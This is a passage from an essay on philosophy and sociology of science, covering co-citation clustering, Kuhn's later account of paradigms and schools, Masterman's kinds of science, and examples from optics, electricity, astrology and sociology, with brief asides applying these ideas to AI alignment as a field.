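As the minimum rises, the number of clusters increases slightly and then falls, because raising it splits large clusters but also dissolves small ones. At a minimum of 10, nearly nine in ten of these highly cited documents belonged to no cluster.

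Most of the clusters made sense as specialties, such as plate tectonics, particle physics and the crystal structure of enzymes. Small and Griffith checked two of them by looking at the titles of the papers that cited each document. In the nuclear physics cluster, linked documents were cited by papers with similar title words, and the words changed gradually from nuclear reactions to fission along a chain of links. The chapter also points out that the study could easily have failed, because the documents might have had almost no links, or so many that they all fell into one cluster.

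So there is good evidence that scientists' citations divide into specialties, and that an analyst can find many of them without knowing the science. The title words show that the papers in a cluster concern related subjects, but not that their authors were in contact or judged research in the same way.

The biggest cluster was too broad to be a specialty. It covered biomedicine in general, with 801 documents at the lowest minimum, and even at the highest it was as varied as a whole discipline. Small and Griffith found that 29 of the 31 documents most often cited together in this cluster were about methods. One was O. H. Lowry's paper on measuring proteins, which was heavily cited alongside each of the other methods papers. After removing the methods papers and setting the minimum at 4, Small and Griffith got 74 clusters, each about as narrow as a specialty.

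Removing these papers was reasonable if the aim was to find specialties, but it required a judgment about what they were for. Some might count as paradigms in Masterman's artefact sense. That would be hard to argue for Lowry's paper, since researchers who use it to measure the protein in a sample do not usually model their whole problem on it.

More oddly, plate tectonics was indirectly linked to biomedicine because researchers in both fields used the same statistical technique for sorting things into groups. Computer science had no link to mathematics, because mathematicians cite sparingly and few of their papers had reached ten citations in the quarter. A citation map of a small field such as AI alignment could leave out whole groups in the same way, before the analyst clustered anything.

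Newer programs for finding communities in networks partly avoid the chaining problem by looking for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. The analyst still has to choose how finely to divide the network. Many of these programs have a "resolution" setting that produces either fewer, larger groups or more numerous, smaller ones.

### From clusters to paradigms

Small hoped to connect co-citation clusters with Kuhn's ideas. In *Co-citation Context Analysis and the Structure of Paradigms*, Small (1980) noted that people often assume the members of an invisible college share an intellectual perspective, sometimes called a paradigm. Context analysis means reading the passages where authors cite a paper to see why they cite it. This adds information that citation counts leave out, since one author may cite a paper as a model and another as a mistake.

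*Mapping the Structure of Science* includes a bolder attempt to connect citations with Kuhn. Small followed 30 specialties from 1970 to 1973. In a third of them, only one or two of the documents in the first year's cluster remained by the fourth year. The chapter suggests that if such turnover accompanies Kuhn's revolutions, each specialty has a revolution every twelve years on average, since a third had one in four years.

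Turnover in a specialty's highly cited papers does not by itself show that a revolution has occurred. Price had found that new papers tend strongly to cite recent ones, with a half-life of two or three years. A specialty could therefore replace most of its highly cited papers in four years while keeping its foundations. Researchers also stop citing a result once everyone knows it, which happens when normal science is going well. Kuhn allowed for very small revolutions, so one every twelve years is not absurd. But someone would have to read the old and new papers to find out whether an incompatible theory had replaced the old one.

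Small also made a more detailed study of research on collagen, the protein that gives connective tissue its strength. Until the 1960s, researchers regarded collagen as inert and studied only its structure. In 1969, they discovered a genetically distinct type, and over the next two years they confirmed a theory that collagen has a soluble precursor. The specialty's research changed direction sharply. But a theory had predicted the precursor, and researchers kept the older picture of collagen as a triple helix, so the episode looks at least as much like a success of normal science as a revolution.

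Citations are also a poor guide to exemplars. Physicists learn mechanics from the pendulum as students, but they seldom cite Galileo or Huygens when they use what they learned. A heavily cited paper might be a standard reference for a measurement, a useful survey or a famous error, and its citation count does not distinguish these from an exemplar. Crane admitted that the early studies had dealt much more with how scientists communicate than with what they communicate.

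### Rival schools and separate specialties

When two clusters have few links between them, their researchers may be rivals who reject each other's approach to the same subject, or specialists in different subjects who have no quarrel.

Crane used "school" for a group that has closed itself off. Harvey reports that she compared schools to religious sects and thought a school could avoid criticism from outside referees by founding its own journal. Her example was the operant psychologists, who followed B. F. Skinner in studying how behaviour is shaped by its consequences. She relied on David Krantz's *The separate worlds of operant and non-operant psychology* (1971). The isolation he documented seems to have lasted. According to an abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club, between 1970 and 1989 the main journal of operant research continued to cite its own articles at a higher rate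 than related journals did.

A high rate of self-citation shows that a group keeps to itself, but not that it is a school in Kuhn's sense. Specialists in deep-sea worms might cite almost nobody outside their group without disagreeing with anyone, while schools that argue with one another cite each other often. Rival groups may cite each other rarely or often, so an analyst cannot measure rivalry by counting citations between them.

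Psychologists have run into this problem when trying to decide which school dominates their discipline. In papers from 1999 and 2004, Richard Robins, Jessica Tracy and their colleagues compared psychoanalysis, behaviourism, cognitive psychology and neuroscience. They searched dissertations and four leading general journals for keywords, and counted how often those journals cited each school's specialist journals. Cognitive psychology seemed to be rising and behaviourism declining, while neuroscience seemed marginal.

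Joseph Spear (2007), in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?*, thought earlier researchers had asked the wrong question. They had reported raw numbers of citations to cognitive journals, which were a tiny share of everything the four general journals cited. Even the three specialist journals that the general journals cited most, in social, clinical and developmental psychology, together received only 5.8% of the citations in 2004. Using a wider set of measures, Spear found that neuroscience had grown in much the same way as cognitive psychology. He concluded that both were new specialties that had joined the existing ones, and that neither had come to dominate the discipline.

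Spear's best evidence for this is the growth of cognitive neuroscience, which combines the two approaches. If psychologists can work in both at once, they are probably not rivals, at least where they overlap. The argument does not extend to behaviourism and psychoanalysis, whose supporters have often given conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. Spear also acknowledged that psychologists who study very different subjects might still share underlying assumptions, and dividing them by subject would not show this.

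He added that if psychologists need to count citations to find out which school is dominant, then none is, because everyone in the field would already know if one were. That seems broadly right, although it relies on psychologists' own judgments instead of citations. Those judgments are worth collecting, and one could also ask psychologists which other groups they think are mistaken.

In the six-paper example, four later papers cite both C and D. They might use a result from each, or describe C and D as opposing theories and argue for one. The count is four in both cases, so an analyst has to read the passages to tell which, as in Small's context analysis. The analyst also needs to find a problem that both groups are trying to solve. If one psychologist explains a patient's fear of dogs by an old bite and another explains it by an unconscious conflict, they may well belong to rival schools.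 If the second psychologist studies colour vision instead, the two are probably just working on different problems.

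## Why schools without a consensus already have paradigms

Suppose two groups in a field train their own students, work on the same problem and disagree about first principles, and no group has general support. The field has no paradigm under Kuhn's 1962 account but two under his 1969 account. His view of how early sciences develop had hardly changed, but by 1969 he thought a paradigm needed the agreement of only one group within the field rather than the whole field.

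Kuhn set out his earlier account in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *Structure*. There he described optics and electricity as they were before either had a generally accepted theory.

### Optics before Newton

Until the end of the seventeenth century, people who studied light had never agreed on what it was. Kuhn divided them into schools, most of which held some version of an Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic theory. Some thought visible objects give off particles. Others thought light is a change in the medium between the object and the eye, or that the eye gives off something that interacts with the medium. Some combined these views.

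Each school drew support from a wider philosophy and gave most weight to the phenomena that its own theory explained best. Its members explained other phenomena by adding special assumptions, or left them for later. Kuhn did not say which phenomena each school preferred, but some candidates are easy to find. If light consists of particles, solid objects cast sharp shadows because they stop the particles. If the eye gives something off, it is easier to explain why people see only what they turn their eyes toward than why looking at the sun hurts. Members of each school could point to a real success that the other school's members could call a side issue.

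Writers on light had no standard methods and no agreed list of phenomena to explain, so they argued with other schools as much as they studied light. Kuhn insisted that they were scientists, because any definition that excluded the more creative of them would also exclude their modern successors. But he thought their combined work was "something less than science". Even so, Newton used concepts, observations and techniques from these schools.

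In his paper in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn listed the geometrical parts of optics among the subjects in which people had stopped debating fundamentals and started solving puzzles by the Hellenistic period, roughly the last three centuries BC. Two people could therefore disagree about what passes between a mirror and the eye, and even in which direction, but use the same geometry to work out what the mirror would show. The schools were rivals over the physics of light but shared this geometry, so it would be wrong to say that the whole study of light lacked a consensus.

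### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's more concrete example was research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. He wrote that there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters, among them Francis Hauksbee, Stephen Gray, Charles Du Fay, Jean-Antoine Nollet and Benjamin Franklin. Their theories all drew on the mechanical philosophy of the time, which explained nature by particles in motion, but shared only a family resemblance. Kuhn sorted the theories into three groups and credited some of the detail to a then-unpublished paper by his student John Heilbron.

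| Group | Effects its members treated as basic | Effects they had trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Early theorists | Attraction, and the production of electricity by rubbing | Repulsion, which they put down to mechanical rebound, and conduction, which they put off studying |
| A much smaller group | Attraction and repulsion equally | All but the simplest kinds of conduction |
| Fluid theorists | Conduction, as the flow of an electric fluid | Several kinds of attraction and repulsion |

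An experimenter's theory affected which observations seemed worth recording. If you hold a rubbed glass rod near some chaff, the chaff flies to the rod and then bounces off. Almost no early compilers of electrical facts mentioned the bounce, because it seemed mechanical to them. Someone who thought repulsion was as basic as attraction would have found it one of the most interesting things about the rod.

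Because the fluid theorists thought of electricity as a fluid, several of them tried to bottle it. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. At least two people invented it independently in the 1740s, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring nature at random would have come across it. Franklin set out to explain the jar almost as soon as he began to study electricity. His success was the most effective argument for his theory, which could explain nearly all the known effects about equally well.

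Even so, Franklin's theory had a gap. He thought of negative charge as a shortage of electric fluid, but never quite explained why two bodies short of fluid should repel each other. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed a version with two fluids, and electricians were divided over it for many years. They soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so both sides kept using what Franklin had achieved. According to Kuhn, electricians became able to take the foundations of their field for granted sometime between 1740 and 1780.

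This history supports Kuhn's later view better than his earlier one, at least for the school that won. Before electricians reached a consensus, the fluid theorists' idea had already led them to a device that gave Franklin a problem worth solving. Kuhn came close to the later view in 1962, when he wrote that the fluid theory had done for its own supporters what Franklin's theory later did, more effectively, for all electricians.

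It is less clear that Kuhn's three groups were communities. He sorted the writers by which effects they treated as basic, not by their training and contacts. He also noted that most of the experimenters read each other's work, so a record of who read whom would probably not separate the groups. And if there really were almost as many views as experimenters, some of the men in the table may have been closer to schools with a single member.

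The best evidence of a school in the 1969 sense is in one of Kuhn's footnotes. Nollet was the most influential electrician on the European continent in the middle of the century. Franklin recalled that Nollet lived to see himself "the last of his Sect", except for one man, his pupil and immediate disciple. A historian can identify a leader, his following and his pupil without first deciding what counts as a basic electrical effect.

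### From a hedge to a concession

Kuhn had partly conceded the point before anyone criticised the book. In his preface to *Structure*, he called his distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic". He wrote that "something much like a paradigm" guides each of the competing schools, and that having a paradigm is not quite enough for a field to become a mature science. He was also cautious in the chapter on optics and electricity, where he said that research is possible without paradigms, "or at least without any so unequivocal and so binding" as Newton's. He often referred to a field's first *universally received* paradigm.

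These qualifications left open whether schools had paradigms that were weaker or less widely accepted than Newton's, or none at all. In the postscript, Kuhn decided that schools did have paradigms. He wrote that a field's maturing need not, and probably should not, be linked to its first acquiring a paradigm. Members of every scientific community, including the schools of the "pre-paradigm" period, share the kinds of things he had called a paradigm. When a field matures, the nature of its paradigm changes.

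In a footnote to *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (included in Libor Benda's Czech translation, Kuhn (2012), *Druhé zamyšlení nad paradigmaty*), Kuhn explained that his circular definitions did the most harm when he used "paradigm" to separate the early stage of a science from the later one. He still believed that rival schools typically compete until some notable achievement, after which most or all of them disappear. But he now thought that historians could describe this without saying that anyone had acquired a first paradigm.

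In the same footnote, Kuhn admitted that his failure to see this clearly had helped make paradigms seem quasi-mystical, like a charisma that transforms whoever catches it. He still thought that fields are transformed, but no longer that acquiring a paradigm causes the transformation. This weakened the 1962 theory. If a mature field is by definition one that has a paradigm, then "the field matured because it acquired a paradigm" means only that it matured. Once Kuhn accepted that the schools had paradigms too, he needed another explanation for why some fields reach a consensus and others don't.

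### The argument for the concession

Kuhn did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but the steps are all in the postscript:

1. The members of a scientific community communicate fairly fully and mostly agree in their professional judgments.
2. Something that they share explains this.
3. In its broad sense, "paradigm" is Kuhn's original word for whatever that is.
4. The schools of an unsettled field are scientific communities.
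5. Each of these schools therefore has a paradigm in the broad sense.

The third step is a definition, and the fourth is nearly one, because Kuhn defined schools as a kind of community. He could therefore reach the conclusion by asking about schools what he asked about every other community, without discovering anything new about optics or electricity. He also said that schools are much rarer in the sciences than in other fields, and that they always compete, though the competition usually ends quickly.

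The conclusion follows naturally if the historian starts with the community. She can pick out a group and look for what its members share without knowing whether anyone else in the field agrees with them, so she could study the followers of Nollet the same way she would study those of Newton.

Kuhn introduced the broad sense of "paradigm" to explain why the members of a group understand each other and judge work alike. Agreement from outsiders can't explain that. If two of Nollet's followers judged an experiment the same way, the reason must lie in what they had learned or believed, whether or not electricians in London agreed with them. This counts against defending the 1962 view by requiring that a paradigm also have the support of the whole field.

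The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because historians use the word "school" loosely. Popper described the Greek philosophers between Thales and Plato as debating critically both between schools and within them, and Kuhn, in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, called the description very apt. If members of the same school debated its first principles, they lacked the agreed judgment that Kuhn expected of a community, and the argument leaves open whether they had a paradigm. A historian has to check each group for that agreement, even if it is called a school.

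The second step also has a difficulty. People may agree because they all defer to the same teacher, or because everyone who disagreed has left. Members of a sect can be very united and have little in common except a forceful leader. Kuhn could answer that they must still learn from something what the leader would say about a new case. That seems right for a group that keeps agreeing about new problems after its leader has died, but it's less convincing for a group that simply asks him.

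Saying that a school has a paradigm is informative only if one names the generalizations, models, values or exemplars that its members share. If anything they shared counted as part of the paradigm, even loyalty, the claim would be true of every united group.

### Having a matrix without a working exemplar

Kuhn's concession is about what he renamed the disciplinary matrix. He wrote that schools share "the sorts of elements" he had called a paradigm, so he was not claiming that every school has all of them or that they all work well. Elsewhere in the postscript, he allowed that communities can manage without some elements. Taxonomists have few symbolic generalizations, and chemists in the early nineteenth century did not all have to believe in atoms. He did not say that a community could do without exemplars, but the five steps do not show that a school has a solved problem that its members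 can successfully use as a model for solving others.

The optical schools show the difference. Each had a model of what light is and a philosophy to support it, which is enough to explain why its members understood each other. An explained observation is an exemplar only if it also helps people explain something else, as Galileo's rolling ball helped with the pendulum. Kuhn said that each school emphasised its favourite phenomena as "paradigmatic observations", but he also reports that the schools dealt with other phenomena by making special assumptions or left them as outstanding problems. This suggests that the favourite cases were not much help. The evidence is not conclusive, because Kuhn covers two thousand years of optics in about two pages and does not follow any school's work from one problem to the next.

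The case for the fluid theorists is better, and Masterman's essay in the same 1970 volume helps to explain why. She described a paradigm in her concrete sense as a picture of one thing that people use to represent another. For instance, a chemist may use wire and beads to represent a protein molecule, and biologists use a picture of language, with letters, words and punctuation, to describe heredity. The picture has content of its own before anyone applies it, and this content guides people in developing the theory and limits the directions they can take. Experiments in the new field give the picture a second kind of content.

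Masterman did not apply her description to electricity, but it fits well. People know from everyday experience that a fluid can flow, collect in a vessel and spill out. Electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid therefore tried to collect it in a jar, and they learned things about electricity from the jar that they could not have learned from water. At that stage they had a device and a fruitful analogy, but arguably not a full exemplar until Franklin explained the jar and others could build on his explanation.

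The fluid theorists are a favourable example because their school led to the accepted theory. Histories of science say more about such schools than about their rivals, so they are little help in estimating how many unsuccessful schools also had solved problems to work from. Nollet's followers may have had solved problems that seemed just as good to them. To find out, a historian would have to read what they wrote and see whether they used one explanation as a model for the next.

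Astrology shows that a group can share a great deal and still have no exemplar that works. It was once an integral part of astronomy, and Kuhn mentions it in *The Route to Normal Science* as a school that survived in growing isolation from professional science. Astrologers share a literature and symbols, and a student can learn from an old horoscope how to cast a new one. This resembles how a physics student learns from the pendulum, but being able to cast a new horoscope is no evidence that the old one solved anything. Masterman agreed with Watkins that astrology had been in some ways "exceedingly normal", yet she counted it among the lines of research that eventually fail.

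So if AI alignment contains several schools, Kuhn's later view implies that each has a disciplinary matrix, but not that any has an exemplar.

### Masterman's three kinds of science

Masterman thought Kuhn had treated different situations as one when he described science before a paradigm. In her essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, she objected to his remark that there can be research without paradigms, "or at least without any so unequivocal and binding", because having no paradigm is quite different from having several weak ones. She instead distinguished non-paradigm, multiple-paradigm and dual-paradigm science.

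Non-paradigm science is the earliest stage of thinking about some part of the world. People collect whatever facts are easy to get and interpret them in different and sometimes fanciful ways. Everyone starts over, people never stop arguing about fundamentals, and the field makes no progress. Masterman thought this state was barely distinguishable from philosophy of the subject, and that Popper's account of science as critical debate described it well enough.

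A multiple-paradigm science has too many paradigms. Masterman, writing in 1966, thought the psychological, social and information sciences were in this state. Each paradigm is a technique that defines a small part of the field, and within that part researchers can develop quite advanced technology and solve puzzles in the normal way. But each part is narrower and more trivial than the subject people had hoped to understand, and the techniques lead to definitions that conflict badly. Researchers therefore make local progress while still arguing about fundamentals, and the field as a whole makes no lasting progress.

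Suppose one group of psychologists measures anxiety with a questionnaire, and another measures it by how much a person's palms sweat. Each group can improve its measurements for years and train students to do the same. If a patient scores as calm on the questionnaire but her palms sweat heavily, neither group's technique can settle whether she is anxious. Both groups know how to do their own research, but they have not agreed on what anxiety is.

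According to Masterman, this state ends when someone invents a deeper paradigm that gives a more central insight into the field. The new paradigm may well be cruder than the techniques already in use. Some of the older paradigms then collapse, and others become attached to the new one.

Dual-paradigm science is the period of crisis shortly before a revolution, when two paradigms compete. Many features of early science return, including arguments between schools, but the disagreement is narrower and better defined. The early nineteenth-century contest between particle and wave theories of light is a plausible example. Both sides could draw on a century of careful optical work that the schools before Newton didn't have.

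Masterman claims that multiple-paradigm science is "full science" by Kuhn's own criteria, provided we treat each part as a separate field. In her view, there is science wherever normal science starts. A field could therefore contain several real sciences without general agreement among them. The questionnaire researchers could count as scientists even if the other group never joined them.

This argument depends largely on treating the parts as separate fields. If the two groups of psychologists study different things, they are not rivals, and we would expect each to have its own paradigm. But if both are trying to explain anxiety, treating them separately leaves out the problem they have failed to solve. Masterman was aware of this, since she said that their definitions conflict and that the field as a whole does not advance. Her claim is best read as being about the quality of work within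 each group, and the word "full" is a little generous for the field that contains them.

She also conceded that she could not always tell a new line of research from a new science. Several lines may converge and clarify one another until they form a single science with one large paradigm, and she thought people could recognise this only in hindsight. An observer of a young field can therefore tell that a group has a working technique, but not whether the technique will become the basis of the whole field, survive as one part of it or lead nowhere.

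Masterman and Kuhn both said that a field without consensus can contain several paradigms, but they used different senses of the word and would sometimes disagree about whether a particular group had one. Masterman listed competing schools that publish mainly against each other as a feature of non-paradigm science, whereas Kuhn said in 1969 that such schools have paradigms. If an optical school had a theory of light but no technique for solving puzzles, the two could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about the label. Kuhn would say that it had a paradigm, because he meant a disciplinary matrix, and Masterman would say that it had none, because she meant a working device.

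Masterman's test is more useful for deciding whether a field contains exemplars, because it requires evidence that someone can solve a problem. Kuhn's concession helps explain why members of a school find it easy to talk to each other, even when their work is making little progress.

### People who belong to no school

Kuhn's concession applies to communities, so it doesn't cover people who work on the same subject without forming one. Early natural historians may be an example. In the seventeenth century, followers of Francis Bacon compiled long lists of facts about heat, colour, wind and mining. *The Route to Normal Science* describes how they listed observations that later proved important, such as the heat produced when substances are mixed, alongside others too complicated for any theory of the time, such as the warmth of dung heaps.

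Without a paradigm, or at least a candidate for one, every fact about heat seems about equally relevant. Kuhn thought that even writers who collected such facts needed some beliefs to choose and interpret them. If those beliefs did not come with the facts, they had to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a current philosophy, another science or an accident of the writer's life. But beliefs that one person has picked up by accident are not a disciplinary matrix, because nobody else shares them.

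Kuhn's account after 1969 therefore still allows for science without a paradigm. To show that a field is in this state, one would have to show that its members do not form schools. Disagreement is not enough, because people who disagree may belong to several well-organised groups or to none. Kuhn first described the electricians as having almost as many views as there were experimenters. That description is closer to a field with no groups than his division of them into three groups is.

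A newcomer may also arrive with solved problems from another science. A physicist who takes up a new subject may model her work on problems from mechanics, while an economist in the same field uses problems from economics. Both have learned to work from real exemplars, but they may be unable to follow each other's work or train anyone to continue it. If a field had ten such people, an observer who counted only their exemplars might report ten schools even though the field had none.

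## What changes when a field becomes mature

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn wrote that a mature field has a different kind of paradigm from an immature one. Members of a mature field can use their paradigm to pick out challenging puzzles and find clues to the solutions, and they can be confident that someone clever enough will solve them. Kuhn also expected the number of schools to fall sharply, usually to one. The remaining researchers could then take the foundations of their field for granted and concentrate on puzzles that mean little to outsiders.

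The eighteenth-century work on the moon fits this description. Mathematicians had a definite puzzle, and their success with the planets gave them methods to try and good reason to think that someone able enough could solve it. Kuhn called this confidence a guarantee, which is a little strong. Nineteenth-century astronomers had equally good reason to expect Newton's theory to account for the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than they could explain. Some searched for an unknown planet that might be pulling on it, but they never found one. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravitation.

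In "Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?", in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn argued that a group can solve puzzles only if its members also share criteria for deciding when a puzzle has been solved. A chemist may guess that an unknown sample contains a rare earth salt, or a biologist may suspect that one ingredient in her rats' diet is making them obese. Their colleagues know what result would show the guess to be wrong, and that result would not lower their opinion of chemistry or biology.

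Kuhn's reply in the same volume, "Reflections on my Critics", describes maturity in more detail, at first only for fields that try to explain natural phenomena. Researchers in a mature field make concrete predictions, which was Popper's requirement for a science. For some interesting part of their subject, those predictions succeed consistently, by whatever standard the field uses. Their techniques for making predictions rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why they work only up to a point, and suggests how to make them more precise and more widely applicable. Improving these techniques is difficult and sometimes takes the ablest people in the field.

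The difficulty requirement excludes some useful and reliable work. Kuhn did not count navigation as a science, for example, even though a competent navigator can work out a ship's position from shared rules every time. The prediction requirement is harder for him to defend, because he counted taxonomy and evolutionary theory as sciences, and people in those fields classify and explain far more than they predict. For fields unlike astronomy, it seems fairer to ask whether researchers can reliably solve problems of a kind they specified beforehand.

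### Questions to put to a school

Most of Kuhn's conditions concern what happens inside a group, so one can ask about them one school at a time:

1. Can members say in advance which problems they expect to solve, and do they usually solve them?
2. Do they agree on what would count as a solution?
3. When an attempt fails, do they learn something specific to work on next?
4. Do they blame the failure on the researcher or on the approach?
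5. Can they explain why their methods work where they do, and does the explanation suggest improvements?
6. Is the work hard enough for able people to distinguish themselves at it?

The number of rival schools and the need to defend foundations are both properties of the whole field. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn suggested that a field's maturity shows in what its researchers publish. Before a field settles, they write books that start from first principles and that any interested person can read. Afterwards, they mostly write short articles for colleagues who already know the basics.

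A school can do well on all six questions while its rivals flourish, as in Masterman's multiple-paradigm science. A field can also have only one school for reasons unrelated to solving puzzles. In 1948, for example, the Soviet authorities ended open dispute about the foundations of genetics by making Trofim Lysenko's doctrines about heredity official and suppressing Mendelian research.

### Rules without puzzles

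Kuhn applied his idea of puzzle-solving to astrology, Popper's favourite example of a pseudo-science. Popper had said that astrologers made their predictions too vague to fail. Kuhn replied that in the centuries when educated people took astrology seriously, astrologers made many predictions that plainly failed, and that even astrology's most convinced defenders admitted it.

Astrologers also had explanations for their failed predictions. Forecasting one person's life was far more complicated than forecasting general tendencies, and a small error in the data could ruin the forecast. The positions of the stars and planets changed constantly, the astronomical tables were imperfect, and few people knew the exact moment of their birth. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these explanations. Doctors and weather forecasters give similar ones today, and people accept them as legitimate.

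Kuhn distinguished astronomy from astrology by what practitioners could do after a failed prediction. If an astronomer's prediction was wrong but his arithmetic was right, he could recheck old observations, make new ones or adjust the circles Ptolemy had used to represent the planets' motions. Each posed a puzzle about instruments or calculation, and such puzzles kept astronomers busy for more than a thousand years. An astrologer's prediction could fail for so many reasons, most of them beyond his knowledge or control, that nobody could use the failure to improve astrology, and his colleagues did not think less of him for it.

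Astrologers lacked puzzles, but not because they lacked talent, since Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler all practised astrology as well as astronomy. Astrologers also had rules to apply and a theory that made the rules plausible, but they could not use the theory to work out where they would succeed. According to Kuhn, the tides and the average menstrual cycle were the only cases in which they could say in advance which predictions would come true, whereas astronomers could always predict a planet's position within known limits of error.

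Astrologers belonged to several schools, which sometimes quarrelled bitterly. In these quarrels they mostly attacked the plausibility of each other's theories and made little use of failed predictions. If one school had won, astrology would have had a consensus, but a failed forecast would still not have given astrologers a research problem to work on.

Kuhn added that without puzzles astrology could not have become a science even if the stars controlled human destiny. That is right if the stars' influence was too complicated to trace with the data available. But if Mars had reliably caused fevers in people born on certain days, astrologers would have noticed the pattern, and exceptions to it would have been worth investigating. So whether a group has puzzles depends on the world it studies as well as on how its members behave.

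None of this made astrology foolish in its time. Kuhn compared it to medicine, engineering and meteorology as people practised them until about a century before he wrote, and to the psychoanalysis of his own day. He called these fields crafts. People badly needed them and their rules had some success, so it would have been absurd to give them up for lack of a better theory. Doctors in this position could treat patients but could not do research in Kuhn's sense.

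### If every group has a paradigm

If having a paradigm no longer sets mature fields apart, critics could fairly say that Kuhn kept his concept only by removing most of its content. In the postscript he largely accepted the loss. He thought only people who had "taken courage" from finding that their own field or school had paradigms would think the loss important.

Eckberg and Hill (1988), in *Koncept paradigme i sociologija*, a Croatian translation of their 1979 article, discuss a suggestion that the sociologist Robert Friedrichs made in 1970. Friedrichs thought Kuhn's ideas would let sociologists see the quarrels in their discipline as a sign that it was maturing, rather than an embarrassing sign of immaturity. They could then ignore the constant demand to prove that they deserved to be called scientists. Kuhn's revised account removes this reassurance. The quarrelling schools may well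 have paradigms, but the optical schools before Newton also had them, and optics was not yet a mature field.

The objection is correct about the broad sense of "paradigm". Every school has a disciplinary matrix, so to explain whether a school's members make progress, one has to look at what its matrix contains. Similarly, every country has some arrangement for deciding who governs, so having one does not explain why some countries are stable, though the details of the arrangement might.

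Kuhn's conditions of maturity are more than another name for progress. Without knowing how astronomy turned out, a historian can find out whether astronomers responded to a wrong prediction by making new measurements. A field can also meet the conditions without having found the truth, as Ptolemy's astronomy did even though the earth is not at the centre of the planets' orbits. The conditions may still seem to explain little, since Kuhn admitted that they amount to a description of a good scientific theory, and we already knew that fields progress when they have good theories. Kuhn does not explain why a theory that meets the conditions appears in one field in 1750 and in another a century later, or never.

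### Proto-sciences

Kuhn called a field a proto-science if its practitioners make testable claims but it develops more like philosophy or the arts than like physics. His examples, in his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave, were chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century, the study of heredity and of the descent of species before the mid-nineteenth, and many of the social sciences in his own time. These fields met Popper's requirement, so testable predictions are not enough to make a science mature.

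People in a proto-science criticise each other constantly and keep trying to start afresh. Kuhn thought they needed to, because a field without a detailed framework has no other way to change. He pointed out that artists use "derivative" as an insult, whereas scientists complain about fads and have no such word for colleagues who extend existing work. A physicist who measures a known constant more precisely has helped physics, while a painter who only continues a tradition has little effect on painting.

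Kuhn's advice to stop criticising foundations and work on puzzles applies only to mature fields. For other fields, he recommended Popper's method of criticism and rival theories as the best available, though he doubted it would ever produce the kind of progress physics makes. Citing Kuhn to argue that a young field should settle on a paradigm therefore nearly reverses his advice.

Paul Feyerabend had suggested that some social scientists, following their reading of Kuhn, planned to improve their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. Kuhn replied that they were "badly misconstruing" him. He offered no method for turning a proto-science into a science and did not believe one existed. He repeated a remark from an earlier essay that maturity "comes most surely to those who know how to wait".

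The history of electricity suggests why a field could not successfully adopt a paradigm by vote. If the electricians of 1730 had voted on which phenomenon to treat as basic, they might well have chosen attraction, which the early theorists favoured, and told everyone to put off studying conduction. The fluid theorists would then have had less reason to try bottling electricity, and Franklin might have had no Leyden jar to explain. Electricians came to agree because Franklin's theory worked, and agreeing earlier would not have given them the theory.

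The fluid theorists did more than wait, though, since they pursued their own idea until it led to a device. Kuhn himself said that the transition was worth struggling for as well as waiting for. His argument also does not count against every kind of coordination. Researchers who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on units of measurement or share their data, which at least lets them check each other's results. Kuhn was less careful when he said that other fields would surely mature. The established sciences all did, but they are only the fields that succeeded, so they don't show that others will.

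### Normal science that starts too early

Masterman complained about groups that copy a fashionable technique without checking that it suits the problem. Such a group would pass the tests that apply to a whole field, because its members agree on methods, write short technical papers and have no interest in arguing about foundations.

Suppose a criminologist publishes a study of burglary in one city using a new statistical model. Her students apply the model to other cities, and their students apply it to car theft. The model always produces an estimate, so every project ends in a publication and no attempt ever fails. To find out whether these researchers have an exemplar, we can ask what the model leads them to expect in the next city, and what they would do if they turned out to be wrong. If they have no answer, they are not solving puzzles, even though they keep publishing.

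Astrologers knew that they often failed but could not learn from it, whereas the imaginary criminologists have arranged their work so that failure never comes up. An outsider can detect either condition by looking for a failed attempt and seeing what people did next.

This is harder to judge when a technique is new. For a short time the fluid theorists had a jar that gave them violent shocks, and nobody could explain it. An impatient observer might have dismissed it as a fashionable toy. It is reasonable to give a new technique some time, but Kuhn and Masterman do not say how much, and probably nobody could give a general answer.

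### How many paradigms does sociology have?

In the 1970s, American sociologists argued at length about which paradigms their discipline had. The best-known answer came from George Ritzer's book *Sociology: A Multiple Paradigm Science* (1975). Ritzer defined a paradigm as "the broadest unit of consensus within a science" (quoted in *Paradigms*, a sociology course page at the University of Minnesota Duluth). It includes an exemplar, an image of what the science is about, theories and methods. *Reflections on the Paradigmatic Status of Sociology* (Ritzer, 1978) summarised the three paradigms he had found.

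| Paradigm | What its members study | Exemplar | Methods they tend to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social facts | Large social structures | The work of Émile Durkheim | Questionnaires, interviews and historical comparison |
| Social definition | Action and interaction that result from how people think | Max Weber's work on social action | Observation |
| Social behavior | Behaviour and what reinforces it | The work of B. F. Skinner | Experiments |

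Ritzer did not claim that sociology was mature. According to Williams (1993), in *Conflicting Partial Paradigms*, he held that it had never been a normal science in Kuhn's sense, because the supporters of each paradigm constantly had to defend their basic assumptions against the others. He also thought each paradigm was too incomplete to explain any social phenomenon adequately, and wanted sociology to be more unified. As an example of the conflict, he cited Lewis Coser's 1975 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, which called a rival approach "trivial" and "a massive cop-out".

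In 1976, a study by Snizek cast doubt on the links Ritzer had drawn between paradigms and methods. It found that interviews and questionnaires were the dominant method in all three groups. Ritzer saw problems in the research but allowed that the result might hold up. If it did, he would attribute it to expediency, since questionnaires are cheap, and claim only that each group used its favourite method more than the other groups did. That is a much weaker connection than the one between Newtonian physicists and the calculations they learn as students.

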